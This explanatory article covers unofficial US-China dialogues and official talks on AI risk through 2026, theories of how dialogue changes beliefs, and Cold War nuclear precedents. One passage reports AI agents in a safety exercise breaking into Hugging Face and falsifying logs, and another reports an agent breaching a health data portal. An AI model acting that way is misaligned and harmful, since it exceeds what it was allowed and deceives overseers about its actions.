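# Unofficial dialogues and sister-city exchanges between the United States and China on AI risk

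## What unofficial channels are, and where official US-China talks on AI stand

Unofficial diplomacy is contact between people of different countries who do not speak for their governments. Between the United States and China, it ranges from closed meetings of scientists and retired officials to student exchanges between sister cities. Since 2019, some of these meetings have dealt with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the two governments have rarely discussed its risks.

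People outside government can compare how each side understands a danger, settle what terms mean, rehearse a crisis on paper and draft proposals that officials may later take up. They cannot sign an agreement, order a company to report an accident or staff a hotline. According to AI Safety China's May 2026 newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought a sweeping US-China framework on AI unrealistic. She proposed narrower steps: technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of models, joint or parallel exercises on AI crises, talks on terminology, and a way for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. Experts outside government could start on all of these except the incident contacts, which require both governments.

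Experts' conclusions lower risk only if they reach policymakers, a step known as transfer, and policymakers act on them. Contact between ordinary citizens is further removed from policy decisions. A student or a mayor may come home with a different view of the other country, which may or may not affect what either government does about AI.

### Tracks, exchanges and sister cities

Diplomats and scholars sort these contacts into "tracks" according to who takes part, whom they speak for, and what the organisers want the meeting to produce.

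| | Who takes part | For whom they speak | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials | Their governments | Commitments, official statements, working arrangements |
| Track 1.5 | Experts and some serving officials | Themselves; the officials attend in a personal capacity | Ideas and soundings that bind nobody |
| Track 2 | Scholars, scientists, former officials | Themselves | Policy proposals, shared analysis, sometimes a public statement |
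| People-to-people exchange | Citizens, students, cities, associations | Themselves, or their city, school or association | Acquaintance, study, culture, trade |

Sister cities are cities in different countries that have a standing agreement to exchange visits and projects. In China they are usually called "friendship cities". When an American mayor leads a delegation to a Chinese sister city, the trip counts as people-to-people exchange even though mayors hold public office, because the mayor speaks for the city and has no say over foreign policy. The mayor hopes to arrange something like a school partnership or a trade fair. The host's position is somewhat different, since a Chinese mayor answers to the Communist Party rather than to local voters.

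A meeting of AI scientists counts as Track 2 if they gather to advise governments, as in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Chinese and Western scientists began in 2023. An ordinary conference where the same people present papers does not count, because they are not there to address a policy problem. The think-tank dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao is deputy director, is also Track 2. It would become Track 1.5 if a serving official took part in a personal capacity.

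These labels are hard to apply to Chinese institutes with close ties to a ministry. American analysts have long linked the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its researchers attend meetings as scholars, which suggests Track 2, but if they came with instructions, they would in effect be speaking for the state. On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began, CICIR published an essay that, according to AI Safety China's summary, presented AI as a field in which the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability". By September a foreign ministry spokesman was using almost the same phrase for the relationship Beijing wanted with Washington. The similar wording does not show whether CICIR supplied the idea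 or repeated it.

Because of that closeness, an American participant's remarks have a good chance of reaching people with power, but what he hears may be a message that someone in Beijing chose to send. Naming the Chinese participants' affiliations each time is safer than using "Track 2" to imply that they are independent.

In some meetings, the two sides deliberately send different kinds of participants. On 12 November 2026 Beijing hosted a dialogue between Chinese and American political parties, which the two sides have held 15 times. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state radio that draws on the Chinese Communist Party's International Department, describes who took part. The Americans were party figures, strategists and businesspeople, while the Chinese participants came from government departments, localities, research institutes, universities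 and civic groups. The next day Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the visitors that the two countries should expand dialogue on AI. The American half looks like Track 2, but the Chinese organiser was the country's ruling party, so the meeting also let the leadership address Americans directly.

### The risks both countries face

American and Chinese speakers name much the same dangers. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put misuse by non-state actors first when he said new official talks were meant to keep powerful models out of their hands. Xiao described the same danger more specifically, saying that AI may enable groups to carry out cyber or biological attacks that they are not capable of today.

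Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. CICIR researchers warned that this could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Smaller failures have already happened. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the US government's broadcaster VOA, which cited Reuters. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

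Xiao also warned that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental, AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were Chinese and the AI agent American, Beijing would have to judge within hours whether anyone in Washington had ordered the attack. Prior contact is most directly relevant to this risk, because the harm would come largely from a false belief about the other side's intentions.

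Agreement on the dangers does not extend to the remedies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation only if they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not let itself be brought into a system of risk assessment that the United States alone had defined.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint statement and did not agree on any project or rules. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by the technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs, likened the talks to "setting up the table", a meaningful step given the state of relations.

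The makeup of the delegations helps explain why the talks did not achieve more. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from technical agencies. The ministry seems to have treated AI, like climate talks before it, as another way to steady the relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. The Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to export controls on AI chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules, while the United States avoided even the words "rules" and "standards".

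In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The talks did come first, but other factors could also explain it. Leaders want something to announce when they meet, and the Brookings-Tsinghua group had been discussing military AI for years. The commitment was narrow and had no means of verification. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until 2026.

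### Talks resume in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump had sounded lukewarm on Fox News, saying it was hard to put guardrails in place while the two countries were competing. Bessent was keener and expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not happen until September.

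These talks began inside the trade negotiations. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held a "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade talks in New York, according to state broadcaster CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry presumably meant the first under the trade mechanism, since the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Diplomats and security staff ran the 2024 talks, but unofficial expert groups that want to be heard now have to reach people around the Treasury and the vice premier, whose main business is tariffs.

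Xi visited Washington days later. The two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a standing dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". Guo used the term on 28 September when he said that China was willing to keep communicating through the intergovernmental dialogue (state media outlet Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). When asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, his colleague Mao Ning referred the reporter to "the competent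 department" (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

The incident channel would be a confidence-building measure, a step that makes each side's actions easier for the other to understand. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and find technical staff to run the line. Experts outside government could help draft that threshold, since it calls for technical judgement and their draft wouldn't commit either government.

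None of this was in place by mid-November. Sources cited by Reuters said the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still ran mostly through senior officials (relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private body in New York that organises unofficial dialogues. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed the plan for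 direct alerts about serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and asked both sides to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. The state-run China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by proposing cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

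### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The scope is uncertain from his words because, in the same sentence, he also spoke of barring autonomous AI from "major military actions", a much smaller category than "any" military decisions.

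On its face, the military understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, no statement issued after the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes the two countries preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but it mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In an NBC interview relayed by Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but conceded that they had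 not defined them. For now, the understanding rests on an American official's description of a conversation, and the vaguer Chinese text does not contradict it.

In its readout, China also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

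It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said that both governments had confirmed it and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th or announced a postponement. Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen touched on AI but were not the working session that the September agreement called for. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

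## The theory of how talks between rivals can change behaviour

Unofficial talks cannot bind a government, so they can affect AI risk only through what people believe. Political scientists and psychologists have described four ways this could happen. Talks may correct false beliefs about the other side. They may build a group of experts whom both governments consult, or let influential people work out a solution together and take it back to their own countries. Contact itself may also make people less hostile. The theories differ on who needs to take part and what should change afterwards.

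### Correcting misperception

The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but it could also use that navy to seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whether or not it intended to. When Germany built its own fleet, the British said it could only be a weapon aimed at them.

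The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection as a sign of aggression. Jervis gives the example of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a Senate hearing in 1949 that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. Acheson reminded any country that felt targeted of the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, the Soviet Union would fear NATO only if it was planning aggression. By the late 1970s, according to Jervis, most American decision-makers accepted that Moscow might fear an American attack.

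If this theory is right, a dialogue should give people a more accurate idea of why the other side acts as it does. An American might learn whether Chinese officials see export controls on AI chips as a security precaution or as an attempt to hold their country back.

More accurate beliefs are not always more reassuring. States overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it, according to adambrown.info's notes on Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988), but underestimating it can be worse. In the 1930s the British, who thought mutual fear had helped cause the previous war, took Hitler for a leader with limited grievances and tried to satisfy him. Jervis also pointed out in the article itself that war can occur between states that see each other accurately. In *Psychology and Security*, he wrote that more conciliation during the Cold War might have produced a détente,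 but only a temporary one, because he believed Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence.

### Building a community of experts

Peter Haas, another American political scientist, began with the problem that officials often do not understand a technical subject well enough to know what their own country's interest is. They therefore turn to people who do. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. American and Chinese AI researchers largely share methods for testing models, but they would not be an epistemic community if they disagreed about what governments should do with the results.

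According to Haas, such a group gains influence when officials are uncertain about a problem and ask it for advice. The experts explain how a process works and what is likely to follow from each option. This advice is an interpretation of the problem, rather than raw data or guesswork about a rival's intentions. One of Haas's examples is the threat to the ozone layer, which officials could not assess without scientists. If the experts win lasting positions in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of routine administration. So the theory predicts that two governments will start to use the same concepts and adopt similar policies, and this could happen even if they trust each other no more than before.

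Nuclear arms control is the case closest to AI. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared international understanding on which arms control rested. No leader had lived through a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so their expectations of one depended on the experts' theories and models. Beliefs about losing control of advanced AI similarly depend on theories and models, since the worst outcomes have not happened. Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals, so an AI community might not need full agreement either. Politicians adopted some of the experts' ideas, which then spread abroad. One possible route was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs met.

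Haas acknowledged that how far states follow the preferences of an expert network still depends heavily on the distribution of power between them. John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, in the volume that Haas introduced, indicated that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested. Chips and military AI are highly contested, and methods for evaluating models are probably only slightly less so. A community of experts can also be wrong, and Haas noted that its shared understanding may have serious unintended consequences even when its members believe it serves everyone.

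### Joint problem-solving and transfer

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, developed a method for people who are close to power but not in office. From the 1970s he and his colleagues brought together small groups of politically influential Israelis and Palestinians for private workshops lasting several days. Scholars ran the meetings but did not propose terms. Each side first explained its needs and fears until the other understood them. Together they then looked for arrangements that would meet the needs of both, and discussed the political obstacles at home. Nobody could quote a participant afterwards, so people could try out an idea without being held to it.

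One benefit of working this way is that somebody may notice an option that neither government has considered. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which a Russian participant might have raised.

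Kelman wanted the workshops to change the participants, and wanted those changes to influence political debate and decisions at home. This second step, called transfer, is in tension with the first. A minister's adviser can pass on an idea quickly but may not feel free to think aloud in front of the other side, while an independent academic can speak freely but may find that nobody in government listens. Participants who come home too sympathetic to the other side may also lose the influence that made them worth inviting.

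If Kelman is right, a proposal that participants worked out in the talks should later appear in policy papers, speeches or negotiating positions, and researchers should be able to trace how it got there.

### Contact and prejudice

The contact hypothesis is the main theory behind exchanges between ordinary people. The American psychologist Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), arguing that contact between groups reduces prejudice most reliably when their members meet as equals, share a common goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities or custom. Psychologists have since tested this in controlled experiments.

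A joint science project between schools in two sister cities could meet all of these conditions. A banquet for a visiting delegation probably meets fewer, because the guests have nothing to work on together. The authorities can also withdraw their support when relations between the two governments worsen.

Contact that works as Allport expected changes people's attitudes towards another group, but the security dilemma depends on what governments expect each other to do. An American student may come home fond of her host family in Chengdu and still expect the Chinese government to build the most powerful AI it can. Her visit could affect policy if voters' attitudes limit what leaders can do, or if she joins the government twenty years later. Both routes are slow compared with AI development.

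### Restrain or race

An example from game theory shows when a change of belief would change a decision. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their development of frontier AI or to race. Each number is the value of an outcome to the state making the choice, and the payoffs are the same for both states.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
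| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best when both show restraint. But a state that holds back alone gets the worst outcome, so it needs some confidence in the other before it takes the risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

Let *p* be the probability that the other state restrains, as the first state estimates it. Its expected payoffs are:

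- Restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is above 2/3. At an estimate of 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races. If a dialogue raises the estimate to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the state restrains itself. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 is twice as large but would not change the state's choice, because 0.6 is still below 2/3.

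If racing while the other state restrains itself is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* exceeds 3*p* + 2, which would require *p* to be greater than 2. That is impossible because *p* is a probability. Even a state that is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't make restraint the better choice in a single round.

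Much of the disagreement about US-China talks is over which set of numbers is closer to the truth. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligent AI to gain a lasting advantage would put 5 or more in that box, while someone who expects that country to lose control of its own system would put a much lower number there.

The 0 for restraining alone is also debatable. Jervis recalls the American debate over rushing to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. If a state that restrained could catch up later, so that the 0 became a 1, it would need an estimate of only 1/2 to choose restraint in the first game.

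### Aumann's objection

Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting its rival and to stress, or even exaggerate, what it would gain by cooperating. But the rival can work this out too, so it has good reason to discount what it hears.

The game theorist Robert Aumann stated the problem precisely in 1990. In the first game, a state that intends to race gets 3 if the other restrains and 2 if the other races, so it will promise restraint if that might persuade the other to restrain. A state that intends to restrain will make the same promise, so the listener has no reason to change its estimate of what the other state will do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

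The game theorist Joseph Farrell was more hopeful. Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games* that Farrell thought people should believe a statement if it is "self-committing", meaning that the speaker would want to keep to it once the listener believed it. A promise of restraint passes this test in the first game, because a state whose rival restrains gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. Aumann thought the statement must also be "self-signaling", meaning that the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. The promise fails this test, because a state that meant to race would also want its rival to restrain. It would pass if a state got only 1 by racing against a restrained rival, since a state that meant to race would then prefer its rival to race too.

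Laboratory results give each view some support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had people play simple two-player games, with and without a chance to communicate first. Communication moved players towards the outcome that was better for both, but its effect depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile, as Aumann had argued, when each player preferred the other to cooperate whether or not he cooperated himself. This condition probably holds for AI, since a government that is racing would usually want its rival to slow down.

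### When talk can still inform

Aumann's argument assumes that both states know each other's payoffs, but in reality they don't. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this uncertainty increases the danger but also means that talks can help. In their model, each of two governments knows its own cost of building new weapons but not the other's. A few governments have such low costs that they would arm whatever the other did, but most would prefer that neither side arm.

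Made-up numbers can illustrate how fear spreads in this model. Suppose that staying unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 10, that being the only one with new weapons brings a gain of 0.4, and that the cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The rival then has a 5% chance of being a government that arms regardless. Given that chance, a government with a cost of up to 0.88 has reason to arm as a precaution, which raises the probability of facing an armed rival to 11%. That worries governments with slightly higher costs, and the probability rises to 18%, then 27%. After eight rounds everyone arms, although nearly everyone would have preferred not to.

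Baliga and Sjöström then let each government send a message before it decides. Governments determined to arm call themselves doves because they want the rival to stay unarmed, and peaceful governments also call themselves doves. Governments in the middle mostly want to match whatever the rival does, and they do best by saying they are hawks. This makes the rival more likely to arm, but it removes any doubt about what the rival will do. Once both sides have said "dove", a peaceful government knows that it is not facing one from the middle. If determined armers are rare enough, it can then risk staying unarmed, and the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

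Real delegations are unlikely to sort themselves this neatly. The model shows that talk can carry information even when every speaker wants the listener to disarm, but not that it usually does. It also always has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Some of those who claim to be doves are lying, and Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet and which Hitler never meant to respect.

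Their result also does not cover two situations that matter for AI. If each side has a strong reason to race whatever the other does, as in the second game above, talking beforehand is useless. Talking about intentions also cannot fix a faulty warning system. After an accident like the hospital shutdown that Kyle Chan imagined, the victim's government would need evidence about the incident rather than earlier assurances of goodwill.

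Other scholars have found further reasons to take rivals' statements seriously. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, build arms, change its alliances or strike first. In his model, an adversary's ordinary statements can affect how the threatened state judges that adversary's intentions. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argued that a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public line. They challenged the usual assumption that a hostile state can do the same without giving anything up. Both arguments concern statements by governments, whereas a retired official at a Track 2 meeting may be sincere and still not know what his government plans.

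### Costly steps and checkable facts

An action can be more convincing than a promise if a dishonest state would not take it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

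In the first game, a state that means to restrain gains 2 if a gesture turns mutual racing into mutual restraint, while a state that means to race anyway gains only 1 from its rival's restraint. A gesture that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5 is therefore worth making only for the state that means to restrain. But a state with the payoffs of the second game gains 3 by deceiving its rival, so it would make the same gesture. In that case, a gesture can show honest intent only if it lowers a deceptive state's payoff more than an honest state's. Letting foreign inspectors into a large data centre might be an example, since a state that plans to restrain has less to hide there.

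People in unofficial talks have no data centres to open, but they can help design such a gesture or split a large commitment into smaller ones. Jervis recommends small steps because each side can check whether the other has kept its word before going further, and loses little if it has not. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing.

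Technical facts avoid much of Aumann's problem because the listener does not have to trust the speaker. If American researchers say that a certain test exposes dangerous behaviour in a type of model, Chinese researchers can run the test on their own models. The result may also change how a government sees the payoffs. Suppose both governments learn that racing is riskier to the racer than they had thought, so that each payoff from racing in the first game falls by 1. Restraint is then better whenever *p* is above 1/3. A government with an estimate of 0.5 would switch to restraint without trusting its rival any more. If the rival's racing also endangers the restrained state, reducing its payoff from 0 to −1, the threshold is 1/2, still lower than the original 2/3.

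Facts can also make a race more likely. If experts agree that advanced AI will bring a decisive military advantage and persuade both governments of it, the 3 may become a 5, giving each a better reason to race.

### What the evidence has to show

All of these theories require somebody's beliefs to change. Good evidence of this would be participants' answers, before and after a meeting, to specific questions, such as how likely the other country is to honour a limit on AI, or what would happen if a developer lost control of a model. It is not enough for them to say that the meeting was frank or useful. The size of the change also matters, because even a large one may not cross the threshold at which a government would act differently.

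Talks also have to change the beliefs of people with influence, who may be the hardest to reach. *Price of Peace (2020)* reports two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to update their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so opinion became more polarised. Something similar could happen in AI dialogues if most of the people who accept an invitation already favour cooperation, so a dialogue might achieve more by persuading one influential sceptic than by pleasing twenty supporters.

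A rise in trust can also leave a government worse off. Suppose the true chance of the other state's restraint is 0.3 and a friendly meeting raises a government's estimate to 0.7. In the first game, the government would now choose restraint, with an expected payoff of 1.2, although racing would have an expected payoff of 2.3. A good dialogue should move beliefs towards the truth, which sometimes leaves people more worried than before. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what the other side thought or did.

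Finally, the change has to reach policy. Suppose a participant comes home with an estimate of 0.9 and briefs an official who is still at 0.5. If the official gives the participant's view a quarter of the weight, her estimate rises only to 0.6, and she still prefers to race. It is also hard to show that a dialogue influenced a decision, as with the Lima statement of 2024. Haas's volume compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Such comparisons are hard to make with two countries and only a few years of AI dialogues. A dated document showing that a proposal passed from a meeting into an official's brief would be stronger evidence than a policy that resembles what the participants had suggested.

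## Historical cases of expert contact on nuclear weapons

Rival powers have a longer record of unofficial contact on nuclear weapons than on any other subject. Soviet and American scientists began meeting regularly in 1957, and Chinese and American arms-control scientists did so in the late 1980s. In several of these cases, historians can partly reconstruct who met, what idea passed between them and who took it to people in power. They usually have the least evidence about whether the advice affected the decision.

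### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first one met. A manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein inspired the meeting, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Rani writes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Soviet and American scientists had had almost no chance to discuss security policy with each other before then.

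The idea that passed between them concerned anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists thought these defences dangerous for two reasons. If one country could protect itself, its rival's cheapest response was to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm the defence. Defences also made a first strike more tempting in a crisis. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each side has 1,000 missiles and can shoot down 200. If one side destroys 850 of the other's missiles in a surprise attack, it can shoot down the remaining 150. Without defences, those 150 would get through, and the attack would be suicidal.

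Many Soviet scientists did not accept this argument at first. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and supplies much of Rani's evidence, is the fullest study of how some of them changed their minds. The clearest case is the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who knew him before and after credited the informal meetings he had attended in between. They were not neutral witnesses, since their side had done the persuading, but the change itself seems real. The conferences alone probably would not have changed his mind, but they gave the scientists the personal connections they needed to arrange smaller meetings, where the Americans could return to the argument several times.

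It is much harder to show that the argument then reached Soviet leaders. Scientists who attended Pugwash had access to General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev, Premier Alexei Kosygin and members of the government's arms-control commission, but very little record survives of what the scientists told them. Matthew Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to an interviewer's notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He did value a report on Pugwash's first 15 years by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group. Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he wanted the government to keep supporting the group. He therefore had good reason to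 stress its usefulness.

The timing also makes Pugwash's influence harder to judge. In June 1967, three years after the delegation head changed his mind, Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara argued for limits on missile defences, and Kosygin still defended them as a way to save lives. If scientists had already put the American case to him, it had not convinced him. He was also hearing it directly from American officials, who would have made it even if Pugwash had never existed.

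Adler considers those officials important because the US government chose the American experts' theories as the basis for its negotiations with Moscow. The 1972 treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide missile defence and allowed each two anti-missile sites, which the governments cut to one in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but Pugwash still holds conferences.

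The rival explanation is that Soviet leaders already wanted a deal. Brezhnev and Kosygin were eager for an arms-control success, and their technical advisers may have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case they would have lost almost nothing by giving them up. The Soviet government did use the strategic argument against missile defence in public and in private talks, but it may just have been adopting the Americans' language. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had given up on the technology and that they still had hopes for it. If they still had hopes, the scientists' argument would probably have been crucial. Pugwash almost certainly changed some scientists' minds, but it is much less certain that it changed Soviet policy.

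Neither delegation was entirely independent of its government. The Soviet authorities decided who could travel, and American delegates sometimes kept in close touch with the White House, partly so that their Soviet colleagues would take them seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms-control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through the Pugwash conferences. American critics called the conferences a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought they served Western imperialism.

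### The Dartmouth Conference

Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, organised the first Dartmouth Conference in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, with President Eisenhower's encouragement. Most of the Americans were writers, businesspeople and former officials rather than weapons scientists. The Soviet side later included scholars such as Georgy Arbatov, whose Moscow institute advised Soviet leaders on the United States.

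The third conference, in Andover, Massachusetts, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Félix Morlion, a Belgian priest who attended, put Cousins in touch with the Vatican, and Cousins then carried messages between President Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to him about the talks on banning nuclear tests. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to allow three inspections a year on Soviet soil because he believed the Americans would accept that number, but they had then asked for more. Cousins reported this to Kennedy and urged him to make a conciliatory speech. Kennedy gave one in June, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

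Cousins, a private citizen, helped correct a specific misperception by letting Kennedy know that Khrushchev felt cheated. But much of the story comes from Cousins's own memoir, and by 1963 he was closer to a presidential messenger than to a participant in a dialogue. Kennedy had wanted a test ban for years, and after the Cuban missile crisis both leaders had strong reasons of their own to reduce the danger. The Dartmouth Conference's main contribution was probably the contacts that made Cousins useful as a messenger.

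The large conferences stopped around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. A Dartmouth working group on regional conflicts continued, and in 1993 it began bringing together rival factions from Tajikistan's civil war.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

A better documented case began on 6 August 1985, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that nobody could verify the halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought private scientists could show that it was verifiable by placing seismometers, which record ground movements, near the main test site in each country.

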